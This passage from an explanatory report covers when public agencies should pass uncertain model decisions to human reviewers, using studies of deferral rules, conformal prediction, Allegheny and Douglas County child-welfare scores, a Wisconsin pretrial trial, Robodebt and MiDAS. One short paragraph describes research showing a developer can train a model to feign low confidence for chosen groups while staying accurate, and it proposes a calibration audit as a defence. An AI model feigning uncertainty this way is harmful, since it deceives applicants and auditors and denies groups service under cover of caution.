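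On those 280 sentences, the workers were right only 71.3 percent of the time and the system 60.5 percent. Referral helped because the system's accuracy fell further than the workers' did. Someone who put the workers' overall error rate of 19.4 percent into Chow's formula, and treated their time as free, would have referred every sentence on which the system's confidence was below about 81 percent. That would have gained nothing, because referral improved on the system alone only with cut-offs below 74 percent.

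An office should therefore measure its reviewers' errors on the kind of cases the model would refer. If the grant office's reviewers were wrong on 28 percent of these cases, d would be 0.30, and the office should refer only applications with predictions between 0.30 and 0.70.

The workers were more accurate when they could see the system's search results and selected quotations but not its verdict, and overall accuracy reached 91.3 percent. In a later round, after the workers had had more practice, this help no longer made a measurable difference.

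Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, used one experiment to choose the cut-offs for passing cases to a person and a second to test them. In the first, 1,501 people each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They could search the web, and they saw a probability from GPT-4o that each statement was true. When that probability was 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time. When it was below 33 or above 69 percent, they would have been right more often if they had copied the model. In the second experiment, about 2,000 other people judged statements under several arrangements, some of which gave them only the cases roughly between those cut-offs.

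| Who decides | Share right |
|---|---|
| People, without the model's probabilities | 68.9% |
| People, with the probabilities | 72.3% |
| The model | 73.3% |
| The model if confident, otherwise people without the probabilities | 74.7% |
| The model if confident, otherwise people with the probabilities | 74.9% |

Referral improved only slightly on the model alone, but it saved much of the time people spent judging every statement. They spent about 45 seconds per statement when they judged all of them with the model's probabilities. When they judged only the uncertain ones, without the probabilities, the average across all statements was about 16 seconds.

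GPT-4o is now an old model. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the best arrangement would refer far fewer statements to people and would be barely more accurate than letting the model decide them all.

The grant office might gain more from its reviewers, because they can phone an applicant and ask for a missing payslip. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) stress that it matters whether people have information the model lacks. Studies have tended to find that people without such information do worse than the model. Referring cases to reviewers for the sake of accuracy is therefore much easier to justify if they can learn something that isn't in the file.

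### Learning to defer

The basic form of Chow's rule gives every referral the same penalty, d, but reviewers handle some kinds of cases better than others. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version in which d varies from case to case.

Suppose the model's confidence is 80 percent on each of two applications. The first depends on a self-employed person's accounts, which reviewers misread 30 percent of the time. The second depends on whether two people live together, which reviewers can usually settle with a phone call and get wrong only 5 percent of the time. If an error counts as 1 and the reviewer's time as 0.02, the expected loss from a referral is 0.32 for the first and 0.07 for the second, compared with 0.20 for either if the model decides. The office should refer only the second. With a fixed d of 0.17, it would have referred both.

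In **learning to defer**, developers train a system to make this comparison, using past cases that include the right answer and the reviewers' decisions. Some methods train the model and the referral rule together, so the model can specialise in the cases it will keep. Others leave an existing model unchanged and learn only when to refer its cases (*To Defer or Not to Defer?*, 2026).

Few agencies are likely to have the right data. Reviewers would have to decide a sample of cases that included easy ones, and somebody else would have to establish the correct answers. If an agency treated the reviewers' decisions as the correct answers, reviewers would appear never to make mistakes, and the system would learn to refer too many cases to them.

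Even good data go out of date, so a rule based on last year's reviewers could be wrong once two of them retire. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) says that its analysis does not cover missing reviewer decisions, changes in reviewers' behaviour or limits on their availability. The paper also warns that it may be unclear who is accountable when a model and a person share a decision.

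### A fixed number of reviewers

Suppose that, with d at 0.17, Chow's rule would refer 1,500 of the 10,000 grant applications, but the reviewers have time for only 600. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes **bounded abstention**, which minimises the loss from errors while keeping the share of referrals below a limit. The grant office would rank applications by how much a referral would reduce the expected loss, 1 − q − 0.17, and refer the top 600.

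| Probability of the likelier answer | Applications | Cost if the model decides | Saving from a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 65% | 600 | 0.35 to 0.50 | 0.18 to 0.33 |
| 65% to 83% | 900 | 0.17 to 0.35 | 0 to 0.18 |
| Over 83% | 8,500 | under 0.17 | none |

The office now refers only applications between 0.35 and 0.65, as if a referral cost 0.35 instead of 0.17. The difference, 0.18, is what one more review would be worth, which can help the office decide whether to hire.

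The limit does less damage than it might seem from the numbers, because the office gives up its least valuable referrals. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) describes Chow's own result on these diminishing returns. Referring a case at 50 percent confidence avoids half a model error on average, but at 83 percent it avoids only 0.17. Since the reviewer is also wrong 15 percent of the time, a referral at 83 percent prevents only 0.02 errors overall, just enough to justify the reviewer's time.

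An office could instead refer all 1,500 and let a queue build up, but each new referral would then delay everyone behind it. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* handles this by making the penalty for a referral depend on the backlog, so a system should refer fewer cases when the queue is long. This uses staff time well, but someone who applies for a heating grant in January, when many others do, may be less likely to get a human decision than someone with the same score who applies in June. An agency could find that difference hard to justify to the January applicant.

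Reviewers may also make more mistakes as they review more cases. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) accounts for this in the referral rule and sets lower and upper limits on reviewers' workload. If tired reviewers in the grant office were wrong 25 percent of the time instead of 15, d would rise to 0.27, and the office should refer only applications between 0.27 and 0.73, even if it had time for more.

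### Conformal prediction

Chow's rule works only if the probabilities near the cut-offs are roughly right. Even when they are not, **conformal prediction** can produce a set of possible answers for each case, with a guarantee that the sets contain the right answer at a rate the agency chooses, such as 90 percent. Applied to an eligibility decision, the usual method, as Hullman and colleagues describe it, has four steps.

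1. The office sets aside 99 past applications that the model did not learn from and whose right answers it knows.
2. For each of them, it takes the probability that the model gave to the right answer and subtracts it from 1. A result near 0 means that the model did well, and a result near 1 means that it did badly.
3. It sorts the 99 results from smallest to largest and uses the 90th as the cut-off. Suppose this is 0.70.
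4. For a new application, it does the same subtraction for each possible answer and keeps every answer with a result of 0.70 or less. This means keeping every answer with a probability of at least 30 percent.

If an applicant has an 85 percent probability of being eligible, the set contains only "eligible". At 10 percent, it contains only "not eligible". At 60 percent, it contains both answers, and the office refers the case. If the model is very accurate, the cut-off can fall below 0.50, and then some applications get an empty set, which Rabanser also counts as abstention.

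The method works because, if the new applicant comes from the same population as the 99 past ones, their result is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100. It therefore has at least a 90 percent chance of being at or below the cut-off, in which case the set contains the right answer. This holds however good the model is, though a worse model gives both answers more often.

The 90 percent is an average over many applicants and over all the sets of 99 past cases that the office might have drawn. For any particular set, the true rate will typically differ from 90 percent by about 3 percentage points, and using more past cases reduces this difference.

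The promise is also easy to misread, because it applies to all the sets together and not specifically to the cases the office automates. Suppose the sets for 400 of 1,000 applicants contain both possible answers. Those sets can't be wrong, so if 100 of the 1,000 sets miss the right answer, all 100 belong to the 600 applicants who got a single answer. The office would wrongly decide 17 percent of the cases it automated, even though 90 percent of all the sets contained the right answer, as promised.

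An office that cares about errors in its automated decisions should therefore use a method that controls those errors directly. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) proposes having experts evaluate some of a model's answers, then using the results to automate as much as possible while limiting the error rate among the answers released. It also works out the minimum expert effort this requires.

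Sets that contain the right answer for 90 percent of applicants on average can do much worse for a subgroup. If they contain it for 95 percent of 800 applicants with steady earnings but only 70 percent of 200 with irregular earnings, the average is still 90 percent. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe the sets as measuring each individual's uncertainty. No method can guarantee 90 percent for every individual without further assumptions. The office can guarantee 90 percent for each group by calculating separate cut-offs, but it needs enough past cases from each group.

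The guarantee also fails if the population changes. If the income limit for the grant rises in April, new applicants no longer resemble the 99 past ones, and their place in the ranking is no longer random. Some methods adjust the cut-off when too many recent prediction sets have left out the true outcome. But the office may not see many of these errors, because it learns the true outcome for only some applicants.

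### Showing prediction sets to people

An agency could show the sets to its officials instead of using them to decide which cases to refer. But a set doesn't indicate which of its answers is more likely. Simeone shows that a suitably designed set is enough for someone who wants the best result they can be nearly sure of and applies maximin to the answers in the set. Someone who wants the best average result needs probabilities. If the set contains both answers, an official who uses maximin is deciding as if there were no model.

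People seem to benefit from prediction sets on some tasks. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact* that sets generally made people more accurate in earlier experiments, including the preregistered *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024). But the gains differed between groups of cases, and people became less accurate on some groups.

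The researchers then examined these differences in preregistered randomised trials on three tasks. Paid participants worked either without help or with one of three kinds of set, and chose a single answer each time. The sets again helped more with some groups of cases than with others. Using separate cut-offs to give every group the same coverage, which many researchers had considered the fair solution, widened the gap.

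This is probably because raising coverage for a group that the model finds difficult requires putting more answers in its sets, and larger sets help people less. Cresswell and colleagues recommend aiming for sets of equal size instead. In an eligibility decision, the larger set contains both answers, so it gives no help. Separate cut-offs would still protect applicants with irregular earnings from some wrong automated decisions, but mainly by sending more of these applicants to reviewers.

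*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025) tested a stricter approach, in which people had to choose from a limited set of actions. Its large experiment suggested that people and AI could do better together this way than either could alone. The task was a wildfire game, which the paper calls a toy, and the paper acknowledges that the result may not generalise. In a yes-or-no decision, narrowing the options to one would leave the official with no choice.

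### Whose cases go to a reviewer?

Abstention can't catch mistakes a model makes confidently, and such mistakes may be concentrated in one group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text. In all five, the models' average accuracy on the cases they still answered rose as they abstained more often. But in a task about whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of the cases raised accuracy from 77 to 95 percent for one group and only from 65 to 75 percent for the group that started out worst. In a task about hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

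The models that Jones and colleagues tested had learned shortcuts. In one dataset of chest X-rays, the task was to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors often treat this with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead of the fluid. It may then give a confident wrong answer for a patient who has fluid but no tube, and who may still need treatment. Today's models are much better, but the same thing can happen wherever a model relies on a clue that is usually right. When the researchers used models trained to be about equally accurate for every group, letting the models abstain improved accuracy for every group.

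A group can also get too many referrals. If most applicants with irregular earnings score between 0.17 and 0.83, they will have to wait for a reviewer, and perhaps find more documents, while people with steady earnings get their grants at once. The office may make fewer mistakes about the applicants it refers, but the model's uncertainty still takes up their time.

A dishonest operator could pass off denying service to certain groups as caution. Rabanser shows that a developer can train a model to report low confidence for chosen groups while remaining accurate overall. The proposed defence combines cryptographic checks with an audit of calibration. If the model reports 60 percent confidence for a group of applicants but is right about them 95 percent of the time, its reported confidence is too low. An auditor needs the model's answers to make this comparison, so the office should record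 them even for cases it refers to a person.

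## Do officials notice when a score is wrong?

Passing a difficult case to a person helps only if that person can sometimes tell when the model is wrong. Researchers can't easily test this in high-stakes settings. A child-protection agency, for example, could not ethically give its staff false scores on purpose. But in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a software fault gave child-protection staff false scores.

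### The fault in Allegheny County

The county runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. After each call, a worker decides whether the county should investigate the family. In August 2016, the county gave these workers the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which condenses a large amount of information from official records into a score from 1 to 20.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022) explains how the score works. One model, trained on past calls, estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home, and another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again. The tool ranks each estimate on the 20-point scale, and the worker sees the highest score either model gives any child in the call. If any child's removal score is 18 or more, the tool flags the call, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss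 it without an investigation.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been using wrong inputs. In an earlier paper with the same main title, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) trace the main problem to database queries that wrongly returned zeros. The model could therefore score a family with a long history in the county's records as if it had hardly any. The county was open about the fault, so the researchers could compare the score each worker saw with the one the tool should have shown.

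Fogliato and colleagues studied 12,680 calls from before the launch and 10,946 from after it. They excluded calls that the law requires the county to investigate, such as reports of sexual abuse, because workers had no decision to make about them. Of the 10,946 scores that workers saw, only 2,458 were exactly right, while 5,836 were too low and 2,652 were too high. Most errors were small, and only about 10 percent of cases were off by more than five points. But small errors can move a call across the threshold of 18, and the tool failed to show most of the flags it should have shown.

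| | Flag shown | No flag shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct score merited a flag | 891 | 1,958 | 2,849 |
| Correct score did not merit a flag | 41 | 8,056 | 8,097 |
| Total | 932 | 10,014 | 10,946 |

### What the workers did

The workers clearly took the tool into account. After its launch, they investigated 77 percent of calls whose correct score merited a flag, up from 65 percent before, and 49 percent of other calls, down from 61 percent. The investigations also seem to have become better targeted. The share that led to services for the family rose from 14 to 17 percent, and the share that reopened an earlier case rose from 11 to 16 percent.

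But the workers didn't simply follow the tool either. When a call merited a flag, they were about as likely to investigate it whether or not the flag appeared. If they had relied on the flag, they would probably have dismissed many more of the 1,958 calls that wrongly lacked one.

Workers were more likely to investigate when the score was too low. Fogliato and colleagues compared calls that should have had the same score, adjusting for the type of allegation and which worker took the call. The odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low as when it was correct. The odds that an investigation then led to services or reopened a case were about 2.8 times as high, so the workers seem to have been right to worry about these families.

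The 2020 paper, which used a somewhat different sample, grouped calls by the score the worker saw. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of the calls that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the others. More than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to open a case, compared with 15 percent in the second.

Scores that were too high had less effect. Workers investigated these calls slightly more often than correctly scored ones, but the investigations were no less likely to lead to services, so the extra ones may have been justified.

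The 41 calls with a mistaken flag are more worrying. Workers investigated them more often than other calls that didn't merit a flag, and the investigations seem to have been less likely to find that the family needed help. Having to ask a supervisor may have pushed workers into following the tool, but there were too few of these calls to be sure. The requirement didn't make the flags binding, since the county investigated only 66 percent of all flagged calls in the 2020 sample, and 57 percent of those with a mistaken flag.

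### A fault that was not random

Fogliato and colleagues warn that the fault did not affect calls at random. They could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the case, and neither they nor the county could reproduce the fault. Families whose scores were too low may have been in more danger than other families who should have had the same score. A worker who heard an alarming story on the phone might have ordered an investigation without suspecting that the score was wrong.

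The results are therefore good evidence that workers didn't follow the scores blindly, but weaker evidence that they could spot errors. Because of selective labels, nobody knows how many of the children in the dismissed calls needed help.

The workers also don't appear to have noticed the fault itself. De-Arteaga and colleagues think workers might have noticed it if the tool had displayed the facts behind each score, because they could then have seen a zero where the records showed several earlier reports. Workers made many sensible decisions about individual families while the tool continued to produce wrong scores.

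### Caseworkers who explained the score away

Investigation rates can't show what workers thought when they saw a score, but transcripts of their meetings give some evidence. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts from Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of possible abuse or neglect and decided which to investigate. For a randomly chosen subset of reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the county would remove the child from home within two years. The teams were supposed to discuss the report first, look at the score, and make a final decision.

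Caseworkers found middling scores useless. One team couldn't decide about a complicated report and looked up the score, but it was 8, which didn't help. Another caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." Caseworkers paid more attention to very high and very low scores, particularly when these confirmed what they already thought. The researchers found no case in which caseworkers questioned a score that matched their own judgment.

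When caseworkers disagreed with a score, they usually looked for a reason why it was wrong. They said the tool gave too much weight to a family's past or a parent's drinking, or that it didn't account for the current situation. Some of these objections were good. The tool didn't use the new report, so a child's new injury wouldn't change the score. But caseworkers also thought a parent's criminal record would raise the score, although the tool didn't use criminal records. They had received three hours of training, and some admitted they hadn't read the materials.

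Only two decisions changed because of a high score. In one, a team had decided to dismiss a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody had ruled out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team was going to dismiss an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. The score was 20, and a caseworker felt uncomfortable dismissing it, so the team contacted the colleagues handling that case. Across all the reports, Eiermann and colleagues found no significant relationship between the scores and the decisions.

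The researchers didn't try to establish which scores were wrong, so the caseworkers may have been right about most of the scores they rejected. But a caseworker who trusts a score only when it matches their own judgment can't use it to find their own mistakes. If the caseworker and the tool are wrong in the same direction, the score will make the caseworker more confident.

The findings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. Practice may well have changed since.

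### Experiments with unreliable scores

People generally did worse when researchers tested them with written descriptions of strangers. *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2020) summarises two sets of experiments in which online workers read short profiles of criminal defendants or loan applicants. The workers predicted how likely each defendant was to miss a court date or be arrested before trial, or how likely each applicant was to default. The researchers paid them for accuracy and showed some of them a machine-learning model's prediction.

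In almost every version of the experiment, seeing the model's prediction made people more accurate. But they couldn't reliably judge how good their own predictions or the model's were. In all but one case, they relied on the model just as much when it performed badly as when it performed well.

They also used it differently depending on the defendant's race. When the model's prediction was higher than the one a person would otherwise have made, it influenced their answer about 26 percent more strongly if the defendant was Black. People were 36 percent more likely to go above the model's prediction for Black defendants than for white ones. So people may introduce new errors when they depart from a score.

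In another online experiment, researchers altered the scores. Participants assessed 40 real defendants using the proprietary reoffending score that ProPublica had investigated, which runs up to 10. One group saw scores lowered by up to three points, and the other saw scores raised by up to three. The first group gave the defendants an average risk rating of 3.9, while the second gave the same defendants 6.0. The difference between the two groups' ratings was a little over half the difference between the scores they saw. Psychologists call this **anchoring**, the tendency to start from a given number and adjust it too little.

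These participants weren't officials, and they had only a few lines of text to check the score against. But experienced officials can be misled by wrong numbers too. Fogliato and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of judges in Maryland, who received sentencing recommendations that people had sometimes miscalculated. Judges tended to be more lenient when the recommendation for a violent offence was mistakenly low, but they tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly high. People had worked out these recommendations by hand from guidelines, not with machine learning, but a judge would have had the same difficulty noticing an error.

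Child-welfare workers can also follow a tool against their own judgement. UConn Today's *Too Hot or Too Cold?* describes Feely's research on a child-welfare risk-assessment tool. In what Feely calls the "tight state", some workers manipulated the tool, and the tool also led workers to escalate cases of families they probably wouldn't have considered at risk on their own clinical judgement. A worker who enters false information to get a sensible result has noticed a problem, but the agency's records will make it look as if the worker and the tool agreed.

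### A pretrial score in Wisconsin

The best test of whether a score helps officials is to give it to them in some cases and not in others. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, with the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates whether people who have been arrested will miss court or commit new crimes if released before trial. The score comes from a fixed formula, not machine learning, and uses nine factors covering age and criminal history. A second set of rules turns it into a recommendation to release the person on a promise to return or to require cash bail.

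From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the officials who ran first court hearings saw the recommendation in a randomly chosen half of cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data on 1,891 first arrests.

Random assignment let the researchers work around selective labels. The two halves should contain the same mix of people, so if the recommendations improve decisions, the half with recommendations should have more people who are released without bail and stay out of trouble, or fewer who are released and commit a crime. The researchers can measure this difference even though they can't calculate the accuracy of the decisions in either half.

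Judges went against the system's recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Seeing the recommendation made them agree with it about 5.6 percentage points more often, but made no significant difference to how often they were wrong. They also didn't get noticeably better at choosing when to depart from it.

The formula's recommendations were harsher than the judges' decisions. Following them every time would have required bail from more people who wouldn't have committed a crime if released. Llama 3, a language model that is now old, was also too harsh when the researchers gave it the same facts. The researchers calculate that the judges' decisions were better than the formula's recommendations if needless bail is at least about 1.8 times as bad as releasing someone who then commits a crime. For lower ratios, they couldn't tell from the data which were better.

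*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports similar final results. Seeing the score changed officials' decisions a little. Among people with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45 percent were released without bail when the official saw the score, compared with 58 percent when the official did not. Overall, 28 percent of people in the group with scores were accused of a new crime before their case ended, compared with 27 percent in the group without. The groups did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

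Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The score separated people poorly, since those with high scores missed court only a little more often than those with low ones. Bail also seems to have made little difference, since they estimate that only about 5 percent of people would have behaved differently because of the decision. If so, even an official who spotted every wrong score could have changed the results only slightly.

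Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases in which the recommendation would help judges. They found it worth showing only when the scores for missing court and for new crime were both fairly high and the formula also warned of violence. Showing it only in those cases would have reduced the error rate by just one percentage point. This pattern is rather like the Douglas County caseworkers' habit of ignoring middling scores.

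### What could explain the difference?

The Allegheny workers had information that didn't depend on the score. They heard or read the allegation, and they could open the county's records. The tool had replaced some of the family history with zeros, but the records still had it right. This made the fault unusually easy to work around. If the records had also been wrong, the workers would probably have made the same mistake as the tool. The online participants had only a short profile, so they had no good way to tell a false score from a true one.

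Officials also need time to use the information they have. The Douglas County teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three on the family's history. Research reviewed by Fogliato and colleagues suggests that time pressure and complicated tasks make people rely too much on automated advice. A benefits officer who has to process a claim every minute might not have time to open the records, even if they were perfect.

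Officials' authority to depart from a score also matters. In Allegheny, workers could dismiss most calls themselves and could ask a supervisor about the rest. An official who must justify every departure in writing, but never has to justify agreement, has a good reason to agree. Some agencies have forbidden departures altogether, so noticing a mistake there makes little difference.

Feedback could help officials learn when to trust a score, but they often hear about only one kind of error. Studies have found that people rely less on a system after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake. A hotline worker may hear that an investigation found nothing, but will rarely hear about a child who came to harm after a dismissed call unless somebody reports the family again. The worker could reasonably conclude that the tool overestimates risk, even though it also misses children in danger.

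The effect of experience is less clear. Cheng and Chouldechova's *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced hotline workers' decisions followed the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior workers, who had worked before the tool existed. This suggests that an agency with high staff turnover could gradually lose the people who know how to work without the score. But Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that experienced workers compensated better for the faulty scores.

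These explanations are plausible, but the Allegheny studies can't confirm them, because the researchers couldn't vary the workers' information, time or authority. The explanations are worth testing with past cases, where a false score can't hurt anyone.

### Is human oversight an empty safeguard?

Ben Green, a critic of relying on officials to catch a model's mistakes, thinks the practice may be circular. An agency adopts a model because it thinks people make poor decisions, then asks the same people to correct the model. Green and Chen call this an "empty cycle of oversight" and argue that their participants couldn't provide the oversight such systems require. If they are right, keeping a person involved can do harm, because it makes an unreliable model look safe.

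Officials may know things about a case that aren't in the model's data, which could help them notice when a score is wrong. Green and Chen themselves say that online experiments can't replace studies of real workplaces, and several workplace studies are more encouraging.

In Allegheny, workers kept the racial gap in investigations smaller than the tool alone would have made it. After the launch, they investigated 62 percent of calls involving Black children and 53 percent of other calls, the same 9-point gap as before. If the county had investigated the same number of calls but chosen those with the highest scores, the figures would have been 66 and 51 percent, a 15-point gap. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) quotes a worker who thought that a prison term from ten years ago "has nothing to do with what's going on today". The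 smaller gap means that the workers weren't just approving the tool's choices, though it doesn't prove that their decisions were better.

The strongest evidence against Green's view is a randomised trial of 4,681 reports to an American child-protection agency (Grimon and Mills, 2025, *Better Together?*). For a randomly selected group of families, teams could consult a score from 1 to 20, which they were free to ignore or disagree with. They looked at it in at least 73 percent of the decisions where it was available. Children in this group later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, even though the agency investigated the same share of reports in both groups.

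The gains came mainly from complicated cases, and the teams didn't achieve them by investigating more of the children with high scores. Judging from the notes of the teams' discussions, Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from searching through a family's history, which let them concentrate on what had changed. They also estimate that the teams with the score did better than the score would have done alone. They had to estimate this because the agency couldn't legally let the tool decide by itself.

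Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo's *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (2026) reports a second trial, which covered 4,752 referrals in Northampton County over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave more of them services, but treated the others much the same. Fewer reports of maltreatment followed. Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities.

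These trials show that officials with a useful score and real freedom to depart from it can do better than officials without a score. But neither trial gave officials faulty scores, so they don't directly answer Green's doubt that people can catch a model's mistakes. The Allegheny fault is a better test, and it partly supports both sides. Workers there protected many families from wrong scores, but their decisions didn't alert the county to the fault. An agency that relies on its staff to notice a broken model could easily go a long time without learning of the fault, so it should also check the model's inputs and outputs directly.

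### Does it help to show officials the uncertainty?

Showing officials how uncertain a score is might help when they can't easily tell for themselves, but there is little evidence that it does. None of the field studies above compared officials who saw a measure of uncertainty with officials who saw only the score.

The screen in Douglas County came fairly close to what a statistician might recommend, because beside the score it showed the percentage of children with that score whom the county was likely to remove from home. The figure was below 5 percent for scores under 9 and only 35 percent at 20, so most children with the highest score would stay at home. Someone who didn't know this could take a 12 out of 20 to mean that removal was more likely than not. But in the recorded meetings, caseworkers discussed the score and never mentioned the percentages. Eiermann and colleagues suggest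 that the single large number may have drawn their attention, or that the percentages in the middle of the scale were too similar to be of much use.

General warnings don't seem to help much either. In an online experiment with 225 people, predictions of reoffending were right 54 percent of the time without a score, 51 percent with a score, and 53.5 percent with a score and a written warning about possible racial bias. None of these differences was statistically significant. The warning copied language that Wisconsin's Supreme Court had recommended, but it didn't say which scores were likely to be wrong, so it gave people no reason to treat one defendant differently from another.

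More detailed information can help on some tasks, as prediction sets did, and as GPT-4o's probabilities did in the study by Agarwal and colleagues. But that study compared showing people the probabilities with giving them no help from a model, so it doesn't show that a probability is better than a plain verdict. Green and Chen tried six ways of presenting a prediction, and people were poor at judging its quality in all of them. Explanations of how a model reached its score can also backfire by making people trust it more, according to research reviewed by Fogliato and colleagues.

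The Douglas County caseworkers also had a problem that a better display wouldn't have solved. The rules required them to either investigate or dismiss a report, and they couldn't put off the decision, so knowing that a score was uncertain gave them no other option.

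## What has happened when agencies treated uncertain outputs as settled?

The child-protection workers in Pennsylvania and Colorado could at least disagree with a score. In the four cases below, from Australia and the United States, an agency treated a doubtful output as settled, or nearly did, and mostly left other people to prove it wrong. Three of the systems applied fixed rules rather than machine learning, and the fourth was a language model.

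### Robodebt

Australia pays unemployment and student benefits by the fortnight, and the amount depends on what a person earned in that fortnight. But the tax office often knows only what an employer paid the person over a whole year. A scheme that began as a pilot in 2015 and became known as Robodebt compared the two sets of records automatically. If they disagreed and the person didn't supply payslips or bank statements, the system divided the year's income equally among the fortnights. It then charged the person for any benefits that the average seemed to rule out.

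Suppose a benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight.

| While she was claiming | What happened | What averaging implied |
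|---|---|---|
| Income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The tax record, her reports and the arithmetic were all correct. The debt came entirely from assuming that she had earned the same amount every fortnight. That assumption is harmless for someone with a steady job, but people who claim unemployment benefits often have casual or short-term work.

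A better formula would not have fixed this, because an annual total doesn't show when somebody earned the money. This is one of Manski's identification problems, so more annual totals would not have solved it. Payslips would have solved it, and staff had previously done more to get this kind of evidence, sometimes by asking employers. Robodebt left that work to claimants, who might need payslips from several years earlier. The failure was in the procedure. A mismatch was a good reason to ask the claimant about it, but the government treated the lack of an answer as proof of a debt.

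The errors harmed people who had been poor enough to need benefits, and some repaid money they had never owed. News outlets were reporting their complaints by early 2017, and tribunal members cancelled individual debts. But the government continued the scheme until November 2019, when it conceded in court that it had no legal basis for a debt calculated this way. In May 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million on 470,000 debts. A royal commission reported in 2023 that officials had received legal advice against averaging before the scheme started.

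### MiDAS

Michigan drew an even stronger conclusion from mismatched records, that people had committed fraud. In October 2013 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers' records, largely by fixed rules. One rule spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt spread annual earnings over fortnights. When the records disagreed, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked. If they didn't reply in time, the system could find them guilty of fraud without an official reviewing the case.

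A mismatch between the two sets of records can suggest that the state paid someone too much. Fraud also requires intent, and neither set contained information about that. But people found to have committed fraud faced penalties of up to four times the overpayment, plus interest, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

Claimants and their lawyers challenged the fraud findings, and the agency stopped making them automatically in 2015. It then reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and concluded that about 93 percent were wrong. Like the 70 percent of wrong flags in the hypothetical benefits office, this figure covers only cases the system flagged. It doesn't show how often MiDAS was wrong about all claims, although people sometimes call it the system's error rate. Some of the people wrongly accused of fraud may still have owed money, because an honest mistake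 can also lead to an overpayment.

Under the threshold formula, acting on findings that are right 7 percent of the time makes sense only if catching a fraud does at least 13 times as much good as a false accusation does harm. Few people would accept that ratio when those accused face fourfold penalties.

In the agency's completed review, 85 percent of about 40,000 fully automated findings were wrong, as were 44 percent of about 22,600 findings in which staff had played some part. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so the gap doesn't measure how much the staff helped. But the 44 percent error rate suggests that adding a person to the process did not make it safe.

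MiDAS failed in both its model and its procedure. The model spread earnings over the weeks, which created mismatches where none existed. A more accurate rule would have reduced these, but the procedure would still have turned the remaining mismatches into findings of fraud.

### The Integrated Assessment Tool

Robodebt and MiDAS's automatic fraud findings have ended, but Australia still uses its Integrated Assessment Tool, which determines how much subsidised help older people get at home. It is much less clear whether this tool's results are generally wrong.

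A trained assessor interviews the older person, usually at home. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* explains that the assessor enters information about mobility, cognition, daily living and wider circumstances into a tool, which converts it into scores. The tool then applies rules to put the person in one of eight funding classes. A separate algorithm sets the person's priority for Support at Home, the programme that provides the help.

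This is a fixed formula. The Australian National Audit Office calls it a rules-based algorithm in *Aged care single assessment system*. The health department told The Medical Republic that it was not aware of AI being used in these assessments (*DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question*).

Internal documents that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing released under freedom of information law describe the formula's three layers. It considers what the person can do, then how well their needs are already being met, and finally "compounding factors" that make their situation more complicated than that of people with similar abilities. The published rules explain the first two layers but omit the third, which consists of regression equations that weight several facts and add them up.

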